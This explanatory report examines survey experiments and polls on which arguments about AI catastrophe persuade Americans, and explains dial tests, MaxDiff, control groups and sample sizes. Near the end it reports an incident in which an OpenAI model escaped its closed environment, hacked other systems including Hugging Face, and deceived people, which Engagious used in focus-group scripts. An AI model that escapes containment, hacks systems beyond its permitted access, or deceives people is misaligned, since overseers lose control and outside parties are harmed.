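# Survey experiments on which AI catastrophe arguments persuade the public

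## The arguments being tested and what the public already believes

Since 2023, academics, campaign groups and polling firms have run message tests, in which they show members of the public short arguments about the dangers of advanced AI and record their reactions. Some message tests only ask people which argument they prefer. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign which argument, if any, each respondent reads, then compare the groups' answers to see whether reading it had an effect.

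People run these tests because different arguments can support the same policy. Someone who wants to require government approval before powerful AI models are released can cite runaway machines, home-made viruses, lost jobs or the influence of technology billionaires, but a thirty-second advertisement has room for only one. Campaigners want to know which to pick. Companies that oppose the policy want to know which arguments they must answer and which replies work, and scholars want to know how people form views about an unprecedented danger.

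Five arguments come up repeatedly. The loss-of-control argument is roughly that companies are building machines that may soon be smarter than any person, and nobody knows how to make them reliably do what people want. A machine with aims of its own could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, who brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

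The misuse argument is that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe, even if the AI does what it is told. An AI that can help a chemist or a programmer can also help a terrorist make a biological weapon or a criminal gang shut down a hospital's computers. The more capable and available AI becomes, the less skill an attacker needs.

Racing arguments start from competition, and people use them both for and against caution. Some argue that companies and countries desperate to be first will skip the safety work, so somebody has to slow them all down together. Others argue that if America slows down, China will not, and the country that wins will set the terms for everyone else.

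The job-loss argument is that AI will do the work people now rely on for income, at lower cost and before new work appears. This was Theusch's main worry, and he pictured self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. Researchers often group job loss with harm to children and the cost of data centres as present harms, meaning harms that people already see or expect soon.

The argument about company power is that a few very rich firms are making decisions for everybody. Their executives are unelected and have the money to shape the laws meant to restrain them.

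### From one sentence to a crowded field

In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave pollsters a compact version of the loss-of-control argument with famous signatories. The research group Rethink Priorities soon found 59% support for making extinction risk a priority, according to Longterm Wiki's *Public Opinion & Awareness*, a compilation of survey results.

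Surveys about AI were already common by then. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Since then, the funders of these questions and their reasons for funding them have changed.

Advocacy groups are now among the most active sponsors of polls on AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that nearly three-quarters of American adults support slow, heavily regulated AI development. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for its *AI Crosstabs* (2026). Other groups were critics of big technology firms before they took up AI. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) found that 70% of likely voters do not trust AI developers to give safety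 enough weight. In a Tech Oversight (2026) poll, 57% of respondents said states should be able to pass their own AI laws, while 24% said companies should be spared a patchwork of rules.

Other sponsors ask different questions and get more optimistic answers. Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), a slide deck that the technology think tank ITIF hosts, reports that more Americans expect AI to make things better than worse. News organisations and universities also commission polls, as did the communications firm Bryson Gillette in October 2026, days before the midterm elections. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in the firm's study opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

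### Opinion in autumn 2026

The most reliable poll is from the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, because NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. Many other polls use panels of people who volunteered to take surveys, usually for pay. NORC questioned 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. According to Ortutay and Sanders, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China.

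Politico's poll, which Public First ran online on September 13–15, asked 2,064 adults directly about the risk of extinction. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Headline writers rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

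In the same poll, 48% agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published two days later, reports that Americans want to slow development without stopping it, and that most worry AI models will "act on their own to harm people". These results probably conflict less than they seem to, because Politico's forced-choice question made respondents pick between two positions, neither of which was "slow down". When the Future of Life Institute asked about the options separately, majorities supported both slow development and an immediate pause until safety is proven, and many respondents must have backed both.

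Wording matters even more for extinction. In a survey that ended on April 2, YouGov (2026) asked people how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% were concerned (18% very, 27% somewhat). When YouGov asked in March about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 41% were concerned. Two months after the April survey, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI-caused extinction *likely*. AI had low salience, meaning importance compared with other issues, and only 6% put it among their top two.

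The 27%, 45% and 63% figures are all legitimate measurements from the same year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. A person can be concerned about something they think has a 5% chance of happening, and "moderate risk" is an easy middle option for anyone who is unsure. The polls also differ in whom they sampled and when, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

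### Has concern risen or fallen?

One account is that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and another is that it held near 60%. They can't both be true of the same question, and neither seems to describe a single question asked repeatedly.

The 36% is easy to match. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 in which 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race on earth. YouGov has used that wording since the spring of 2023, when YouGov (2023) put it to more than 20,000 people, and YouGov (2023) repeated it that November. Lined up with later readings, the answers look like this:

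| When | Very or somewhat concerned | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37% | Longterm Wiki |
| Later in 2025 | 43% | Longterm Wiki |
| April 2026 | 45% | YouGov |

None of these readings is close to 67%. Concern did fall by about ten points in some twenty months, too much to be explained by sampling error with samples of this size, but it then recovered. For a fall from 67% to 36%, the starting figure would have to come from a different question. In YouGov's 2025 results, 67% of Americans had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions, but we can only guess whether anyone confused the two figures.

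Other questions have also produced figures near 60%. Rethink Priorities' 59% in 2023 was support for treating extinction risk as a priority, while Politico's 63% in 2026 was a judgement of how big the risk is, so the two figures don't show a trend. Two polls on the pace of AI are more comparable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% said "too quickly" in February 2026, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. Even these two results are not fully comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure" and AP-NORC's three published answers account for almost everyone.

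The newest evidence, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, shows that concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Overall concern has probably risen too, unless moderates have become much less worried.

General concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has changed little since. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share answering "more concerned" was 38% in December 2022 and 52% in 2023 (OODA Loop), 50% in 2025 (Pew Research Center), and 52% in June 2026 (TechSpot, 2026).

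Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, much as worry dipped and then returned in the extinction series. By contrast, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found that fear had declined. When asked for their feelings about AI in their own words, 10% of voters gave answers along the lines of "afraid" or "dangerous", down from 16% in 2023. A stable average can also hide opposing shifts by party. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46% between late 2024 and August 2026, while it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

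Our World in Data warns that comparable long-run opinion data on AI is rare and that most surveys are snapshots. For the extinction question, at least, the repeated readings are good enough to settle the dispute. They show a moderate dip centred on late 2024, followed by a recovery.

### What high concern does to an experiment

These starting levels limit what a survey experiment can find. The same YouGov survey from April 2026 included possible results of AI that roughly match four of the five arguments (it had nothing on racing):

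| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
| The replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| The concentration of power in technology companies | 46% | 74% |
| The creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Suppose researchers show a message to 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000, and the message persuades one in ten of those who were not already concerned. If the message is about human oversight, only 20% of the audience started out unconcerned, so concern rises by 2 points. If it is about extinction, 55% started out unconcerned, so concern rises by 5.5 points. With groups of this size, chance alone can easily produce a gap of about 3.5 points in the oversight test and 4.4 in the extinction test. The researchers would report that the extinction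 message worked and the oversight message had no clear effect, even though both persuaded the same share of unconcerned people.

This ceiling effect also applies to policy questions, since 75% of YouGov's respondents already wanted AI much more or somewhat more regulated. A simple count of concerned respondents misses the change when someone moves from "somewhat" to "very" concerned. Researchers can detect some of these changes by counting only the strongest answers or by using a scale with more steps. Even so, an argument's rank still depends partly on how much room opinion had to move.

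Prior exposure is the harder problem, because the comparison group should ideally never have encountered the argument. Pew Research Center found that by 2025, 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI, and by September 2026 the loss-of-control argument was front-page news. An Anthropic researcher had just quit, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the idea, as Landymore recounts. Politico began polling within days of these events.

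People who have lived through such a month come to the survey with arguments and answers to them already in mind. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, already had an answer to the case for racing China when she spoke to Ortutay and Sanders. She couldn't see why a rival's conduct should stop Americans from being "more humane about it". Showing Stewart a paragraph about an arms race would measure the effect of hearing the argument again. A small treatment effect (the average difference between people who saw a message and similar people who did not) can then mean that the argument is weak, or that it had already persuaded most of the people it could. The experiment alone cannot show which explanation is right. A result from 2023 also may not repeat in 2026, because people may have heard the argument in the meantime.

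According to Longterm Wiki, though, only 12% of people bring up existential risk from AI unprompted. Many respondents who say they are "somewhat concerned" about human extinction may have thought little about it before being asked, so a message could still be almost new to them.

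## How a message test measures persuasion

A message has persuaded someone if they now hold a view they would not hold without it. Measuring this directly would require two answers from the same person at the same moment, one after reading the message and one without ever having seen it. A person can give only one of these answers. Message tests differ mainly in what they substitute for the missing one, and the cheapest tests use no substitute.

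### Dial tests and ratings

A dial test measures how people feel about each moment of a speech or advertisement, not whether it changes their minds. Participants turn a dial or move a slider as they watch, for example from 0 for "strongly dislike" to 100 for "strongly like", and software plots their average position second by second under the video. An editor working on a film about AI might see the line fall when the narrator brings up extinction and rise when a nurse describes her job, and recut the film accordingly. But a viewer can hate hearing about extinction and still come away more worried, while someone who already agreed with every word can keep the dial at 95 without being persuaded.

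Respondents read a message and rate how convincing it is as a whole, and the average rating is its perceived persuasiveness. Ratings are cheap to collect because one person can rate ten messages in a few minutes. But respondents have to judge how a message affects their own thinking or guess how it affects other people's, and many probably just rate how much they agree with it.

Likes and shares on social media have the same weakness. Grow Progress' *Research & Insights* describes a test of four clean-energy advertisements in which the ones that got the most likes and shares were not the ones that changed minds. Grow Progress sells randomised message tests, so it has a stake in that conclusion.

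### MaxDiff

When people rate messages, some give everything a 9 and others never go above a 6, and if most messages score near the top, it is hard to tell them apart. MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) avoids these problems by showing respondents a few messages on each screen and asking them to pick the best and the worst.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used MaxDiff to test which of 18 messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each of the 1,063 respondents saw 15 screens of 4 messages, for a total of 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 per message.

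The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times in 3,540 showings would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.17. Scores can range from −1 to 1. Sawtooth Software, which makes survey tools, writes the same range as −100 to +100.

Respondents pick one "best" and one "worst" message on every screen, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Suppose four messages would raise concern by 9, 8, 7 and 6 points, and everyone ranks them in that order. The 6-point message would be the worst on every screen and score −1, the lowest possible score, even though it works nearly as well as the others. One message would also rank first if all four were useless. So when Trippenbach and colleagues found that their extinction messages came last,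 they could not tell from the ranking whether those messages raised concern, lowered it or had no effect.

Some reports rescale MaxDiff scores, which hides the fact that they are relative. In Sawtooth Software's *MaxDiff scores*, the rescaled scores are all positive and add up to 100, so each is a share of a fixed total. A message with a score of 10 is twice as preferred as one with 5. Anchored MaxDiff improves on this by also asking whether the items matter at all, which gives the scale a zero point. As Displayr explains, every item can then fall below zero. Even an anchored score, though, records only what people say about a message.

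MaxDiff is popular partly because it ranks messages clearly with modest samples. An experiment that split the same 1,063 people among 18 messages and a control group would have had about 56 people per group, far too few to detect differences between the messages. MaxDiff gets around 3,540 readings per message because each person makes many choices. The extra readings make the estimates of people's preferences more precise, but they are not evidence that a message persuades.

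### Before-and-after questions without a control group

A researcher can also ask people how concerned they are, show them a message, and ask again. This measures change in an actual opinion, which is closer to persuasion than a rating is. But the researcher doesn't know how those people would have answered the second time without the message.

Opinions can change during a single survey because the first question gets people thinking about a subject they had never considered, or because some respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Suppose concern rises from 45% to 53% among people who read a message about AI, and from 45% to 50% in a similar group who read about gardening instead. The message accounts for only 3 of the 8 points, but without the gardening group the researcher would credit it with all 8.

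Pollsters often take a shortcut and ask people directly whether information makes them more or less supportive. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a polling firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters were mostly saying they supported Moore anyway, because people use questions about change to report their current views.

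Their experiment with a little-known Minnesota legislator, Tony Cornish, shows how badly asking people directly can mislead. A colleague had accused Cornish, a Republican, of sexual harassment. When the researchers asked people how the accusation affected their support, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. The researchers then randomly chose who read about the accusation and compared the groups' support for Cornish on a seven-point scale. The accusation had almost no effect among Democrats (0.02 points), who presumably had little support to withdraw, but it lowered his support among Republicans by 2 points.

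Barari, Coppock and colleagues (*Are Trump’s Indictments Rallying His Base?*, 2023) found that direct questions about one of Donald Trump's indictments also drew partisan answers and implausibly large effects. A poll about AI could produce the same error, since someone who already distrusts AI companies may say that almost any message about those companies makes them more supportive of regulation.

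### Randomised groups with a control

A survey experiment takes the missing answer from other people. Because chance decides who reads the message, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics, existing worry about AI and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The control group's answers stand in for what the message group would have said without the message, and the treatment effect is a simple subtraction:

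treatment effect = average answer in the message group − average answer in the control group

Suppose people rate their concern about AI from 1 to 7, and the message group averages 4.9 against 4.6 in the control group. The treatment effect is 0.3 points. Researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, to compare results from different scales. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

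Another random split of the same people would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary:

standard error = √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them. With 300 people in each group, the standard error in the example is about 0.12 points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.06 to 0.54. The message probably works, but its effect could be very small or quite large.

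The control group's task affects what the result means. In some experiments the control group reads nothing. In others it gets a placebo, such as a public service video about texting while driving, so that both groups have watched something. A third option is an ordinary message on the same subject, which is a tougher comparison because the new message has to be more persuasive than the ordinary one.

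Dropout can also bias the comparison, even when people were assigned to groups at random. If a frightening message makes nervous people quit the survey, those who stay are calmer on average than the control group. Researchers can check for this by comparing the share of people who finish in each group.

Even a well-designed experiment measures only an average effect. An average of zero could mean that nobody changed their mind, or that half the readers became more worried and the other half less. Participants also read the message because the survey showed it to them, and they usually answer within minutes, so the effect may fade later.

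### How many people a test needs

Chance always leaves some gap between two groups. By convention, researchers call an effect statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because a message with no effect would produce a gap that big only 5% of the time. But if a message's true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all tests would land below the line and miss it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and for that the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With n people in each group:

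smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations

| People per group | Smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations | The same effect on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 20 points |
| 300 | 0.23 | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6 points |
| 1,570 | 0.10 | 5 points |
| 17,400 | 0.03 | 1.5 points |

The same formula applies when researchers compare two messages. Many tests have enough participants to show that a message works, but most have too few to show which message works best. Suppose a message about biological weapons has a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations and a message about job loss has a true effect of 0.2. With 300 people per group, a test would detect the first effect about 96% of the time and the second about 69% of the time. Detecting the 0.1 difference between them would take about 1,570 people per group.

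If the weapons message reaches statistical significance and the jobs message just misses it, the gap between the two may still be well within the range of chance. Reports often overlook this and say that the weapons message "worked" and the jobs message "didn't". Testing more messages also makes false positives more likely. Six messages make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally persuasive, at least one pair would look significantly different in more than a third of experiments, unless the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

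Significant results from small tests also exaggerate the effect. With 300 people per group, an estimate has to reach 0.16 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.1, any significant positive estimate will be at least 60% too high.

Real differences between messages can be much smaller than 0.1. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through the testing company Swayable. The campaigns tested 617 video advertisements against placebo videos on more than 500,000 people. The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not hide their failures.

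In the 2018 races, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points, and the true effects varied between advertisements with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The corresponding figures were 1.2 and 0.5 points in the lower-level races of 2020, and 0.8 and 0.3 points in that year's presidential race. By the formula above, telling apart two advertisements that differ by 1.5 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question would take around 17,400 people for each advertisement. The campaigns typically had about 350 to 700. Hewitt and colleagues could measure the variation only by pooling hundreds of advertisements.

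These were advertisements for candidates, and many voters had already made up their minds. Opinions about AI may be easier to change, so the differences between AI messages could be larger, but they would have to be several times larger for a typical test to rank the messages reliably.

A campaign can still gain from a noisy test because it has to choose some message anyway. If two messages differ by 0.1 standard deviations and 300 people read each, the better one will score higher about 89% of the time, though only about 23% of tests will find a statistically significant difference. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, this sort of advantage was valuable enough to justify spending more than 10% of a campaign's media budget on experiments. A researcher needs stronger evidence than this to claim that one argument about AI persuades the public better than another.

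### Randomised groups measured before and after

Researchers can get more precision without recruiting more people by asking both groups the same question before the message as well as after it. Much of the noise in an experiment comes from people's existing differences. Someone who is very worried about AI at the start will probably be very worried at the end, whatever they read in between. Researchers can remove most of that noise by accounting for each person's first answer.

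The reduction in sample size depends on how closely the first and second answers are correlated. If r is the correlation between them, the number of people needed is multiplied by about 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.8, the example above would need about 565 people per group instead of 1,570.

Many researchers used to avoid this design because they feared the first question would affect the second answer. People might try to look consistent, or the question might alert them to the study's purpose. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (2021), Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared designs across six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once, with much more precision.

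Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, then ran a larger check using six published experiments. They randomly varied whether people answered the main question once or twice, and ran all six experiments in three samples with 13,163 people in total. Asking twice consistently shrank the treatment effects, but only slightly. They still recommend it for most purposes, because a small, known bias usually does less harm than a lot of noise. They say detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes around 1,000 respondents with a single measurement (the formula above gives nearer 800) and 200 to 600 with two.

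None of their six experiments was about AI. A question about human extinction might itself unsettle someone who has never thought about it. If so, asking it before the message would have some of the message's effect on the control group too. Researchers could test for this by asking only a random half of the sample beforehand. For most questions about AI, a randomised test that measures opinions before and after the message is probably the best design available at a given cost.

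### Do high ratings predict persuasion?

Ratings and MaxDiff would still be useful if the messages people preferred were also the ones that changed their minds. For a long time, the evidence suggested they were. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude. They concluded that ratings are valuable for choosing messages.

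In a 2018 review, communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe examined whether messages that get higher ratings also persuade better. Across 151 pairs of messages, the higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of cases, a result just short of statistical significance. O'Keefe also ranked the messages within each of 35 studies by rating and by persuasiveness. The average correlation between the two rankings was about −0.05, effectively zero.

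Both findings can be right, because the 0.41 is a correlation across people and choosing a message requires a correlation across messages. Suppose two people read message A. One rates it 8 and ends up with a concern score of 7, and the other rates it 4 and ends up at 3. Two more people read message B. One rates it 7 and ends up at 8, and the other rates it 3 and ends up at 4. Across the four people, the correlation between ratings and concern is 0.88. Yet A has the higher average rating (6 against 5) and B leaves its readers more concerned (6 against 5), so a campaign that went by the ratings would pick the wrong message.

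Defenders of ratings point out that smokers who think highly of anti-smoking advertisements are more likely to quit later. But this could be true even if the advertisements had no effect, because smokers who already plan to quit tend to find them more convincing than committed smokers do. Similarly, high ratings for a message about AI catastrophe may come largely from people who were worried before they read it.

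*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports on health messages tested early in the COVID-19 pandemic, first with ratings and then in an experiment. People rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on randomly assigned groups. All four made people more willing to follow public health guidelines than seeing no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. One seemed to do better at first, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later.

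*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A survey experiment on AI messages may therefore give a fair idea of which message would change behaviour more, but little idea of how many people would act.

### Can professionals pick the winner?

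*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether experienced campaigners can tell which messages will persuade people. It used 172 real messages on 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. The researchers first measured the messages' effects in a survey experiment. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that 23,167 people took part, with a control group that saw no messages. The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

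Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance at predicting the messages' effects. The public greatly overestimated their size, but once the researchers adjusted for that, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Long experience and expertise in the issue didn't help either. Ninety-one percent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

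General rules about persuasion also do little to predict which messages will work. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code the Swayable advertisements for features that academics and consultants think important, including tone, emotion, the use of facts and who was speaking. These features explained very little of the difference between strong and weak advertisements, and some that predicted success in 2018 did not in 2020. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that concrete or frightening messages always work best.

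Forecasters sometimes have some skill. *Politicizing mask-wearing* asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to predict how well seven messages would promote masks among Democrats and Republicans. Their predictions correlated with the real effects, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople. All three groups expected the messages to work better than they did.

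## Loss-of-control arguments compared with misuse arguments

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote up ten arguments that AI threatens humanity. They then ran a survey for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, to see whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. They called the survey small and scrappy, but it is probably the closest anyone has come to giving people both misuse and loss-of-control arguments and checking whether their beliefs changed.

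### Ten arguments and a text about music

Grace and Young surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person first estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause humanity to go extinct or "be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Ten of the texts argued that AI might cause a catastrophe, and the eleventh was a control. It had the same introduction as the others ("Here is an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity") but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

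The arguments had little effect. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points in the main round, which left out the counterarguments that seem to have lowered estimates in the first round. Twenty percent of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it.

Among 500 people, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each of those 175 people had been equally likely to move either way, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 people (√175). The actual gap of 25 is about 1.9 times that, just short of the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. By this count, the survey doesn't quite establish that the arguments raised people's estimates.

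Some people whose answers changed may not have changed their minds. Respondents answered with a text box, a slider or a set of buttons for ranges such as 5–25%, and slider users' answers shifted more in both directions. Grace's explanation is that it's hard to select the same number twice on a slider.

The ranking of the arguments is the part that bears on misuse and loss of control. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a summary of each:

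| Text | What it claims | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people enough power to bring about a future that others consider catastrophic | Top three |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and put them in more hands | Top three |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | Top three |
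| Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals | Below the top three |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI will pursue goals at odds with human welfare | Below the top three |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it decides better | Below the top three |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI works inside, so powerful AI may do great unintended harm | Near the bottom |
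| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can leave everyone worse off | Near the bottom |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects bring large risks | Near the bottom |
| Control text | AI may contribute a lot to music production | Third from bottom |
| Expert opinion | Typical experts often put the chance of catastrophe at 0.4% to 5% | Last |

Grace summed up the top three arguments as "normal human processes getting out of hand" and the next three as arguments about "bad new agents". Only two of the top three fit the misuse category. "Catastrophic tools" is the standard misuse argument. "Human non-alignment" fits more loosely, because the people it describes need not be terrorists or criminals, only people with a lot of power and unusual ideas about what to do with it. "Speed" is a loss-of-control argument by name and by content, and it involves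 no wrongdoing.

The samples were also very small, with only about 45 people reading each text. A comparison between two groups of 45 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and real differences between messages are often much smaller. If all eleven texts were equally persuasive, the two misuse arguments would both rank in the top three about one time in 18. That ranking would be mildly interesting if Grace and Young had predicted it, but they grouped the arguments this way after seeing the results.

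Expert opinion probably came last because the experts' estimate was lower than what many respondents already believed, as a reader suggested in a comment under the post. Respondents initially put the chance of catastrophe at 24% on average, with a median of 11%, so learning that experts say 5% gave many of them a good reason to lower their estimates. The result is a reason for campaigners not to quote a number lower than the one their audience already believes, but it doesn't show that the public ignores experts.

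The results for the control text, which was about AI songwriting, are harder to explain. As expected, it was among the least effective at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts. Perhaps they thought it was a good argument about music. A campaign that chose its message by these ratings could have picked a text that did little to raise estimates. The ratings also differed little, with every text averaging between 2 and 3 on the five-point scale.

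One can conclude little from the survey except that a short written argument of either kind changes few people's estimates, and that misuse arguments may be slightly more persuasive.

### What people already fear

Polls measure which danger people worry about more before anyone tries to persuade them, and their results are clearer than the evidence on persuasion. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans to choose in September 2026, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 12% gave no opinion. Quinnipiac released these results after weeks of news about rogue AI agents, when loss of control should have been unusually prominent in people's minds.

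The question favoured misuse to some extent, because "AI being used by humans to do harm" covers everything from phone scams to nerve gas, while the alternative was a single, fairly new kind of danger. It was also a forced choice, so it shows which danger worried people more but not how much either one worried them. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and only 33% picked autonomous agents as the greater worry, so at least 40% of Americans were concerned about survival but did not put autonomous agents first.

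*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study by the website Clearer Thinking in which people rated 16 concerns about AI separately rather than choosing between them. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were rated well above the rest. All three involve people using AI against other people, although they are mostly milder than the mass-casualty attacks that misuse arguments usually describe.

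Whether loss of control or misuse worries people more can depend on how pollsters describe loss of control. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, more people worried about a decline of human oversight than about harmful weapons, but far fewer worried about the end of the human race. Extinction messages also ranked last in the MaxDiff ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues.

These findings don't show which argument would persuade more people. The ceiling effect could favour loss-of-control arguments if fewer people already fear loss of control than misuse. A campaign that wants immediate agreement might still choose misuse, but one that wants to change beliefs has more to gain from an argument people don't yet accept, provided they can be persuaded.

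### A real incident in a focus group

Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran two rounds of dial tests in focus groups in 2026, on July 28–29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script failed to make catastrophic risk plausible. The script's reason for worry was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had themselves given warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

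To accept a warning from a company head, people have to trust someone they may not trust about anything else. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, since liberals also heard from the same three men.

Between the two rounds, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Its targets included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with this story. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious writes that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

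This account is plausible, but Engagious did not randomise anything, and no comparable group heard the second script without the Hugging Face story. Other parts of the script also changed. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The participants' reactions could reflect any of these changes, or differences in who attended. The summary doesn't report group sizes, dial scores or a sponsor, so a reader can't judge how large "sizable" was or who funded the research.

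Based on the two rounds, Engagious recommends a script that begins with present harms such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. Next is the Hugging Face story, a real loss-of-control incident that prepares the audience for the later arguments about both misuse and loss of control. The script then turns to future dangers, first people using AI to cause catastrophic harm, then people using it to gain control over others, and finally AI as a threat by itself. The case for regulation follows. The usual short version, from present harms to misuse to loss of control, leaves out the Hugging Face story.

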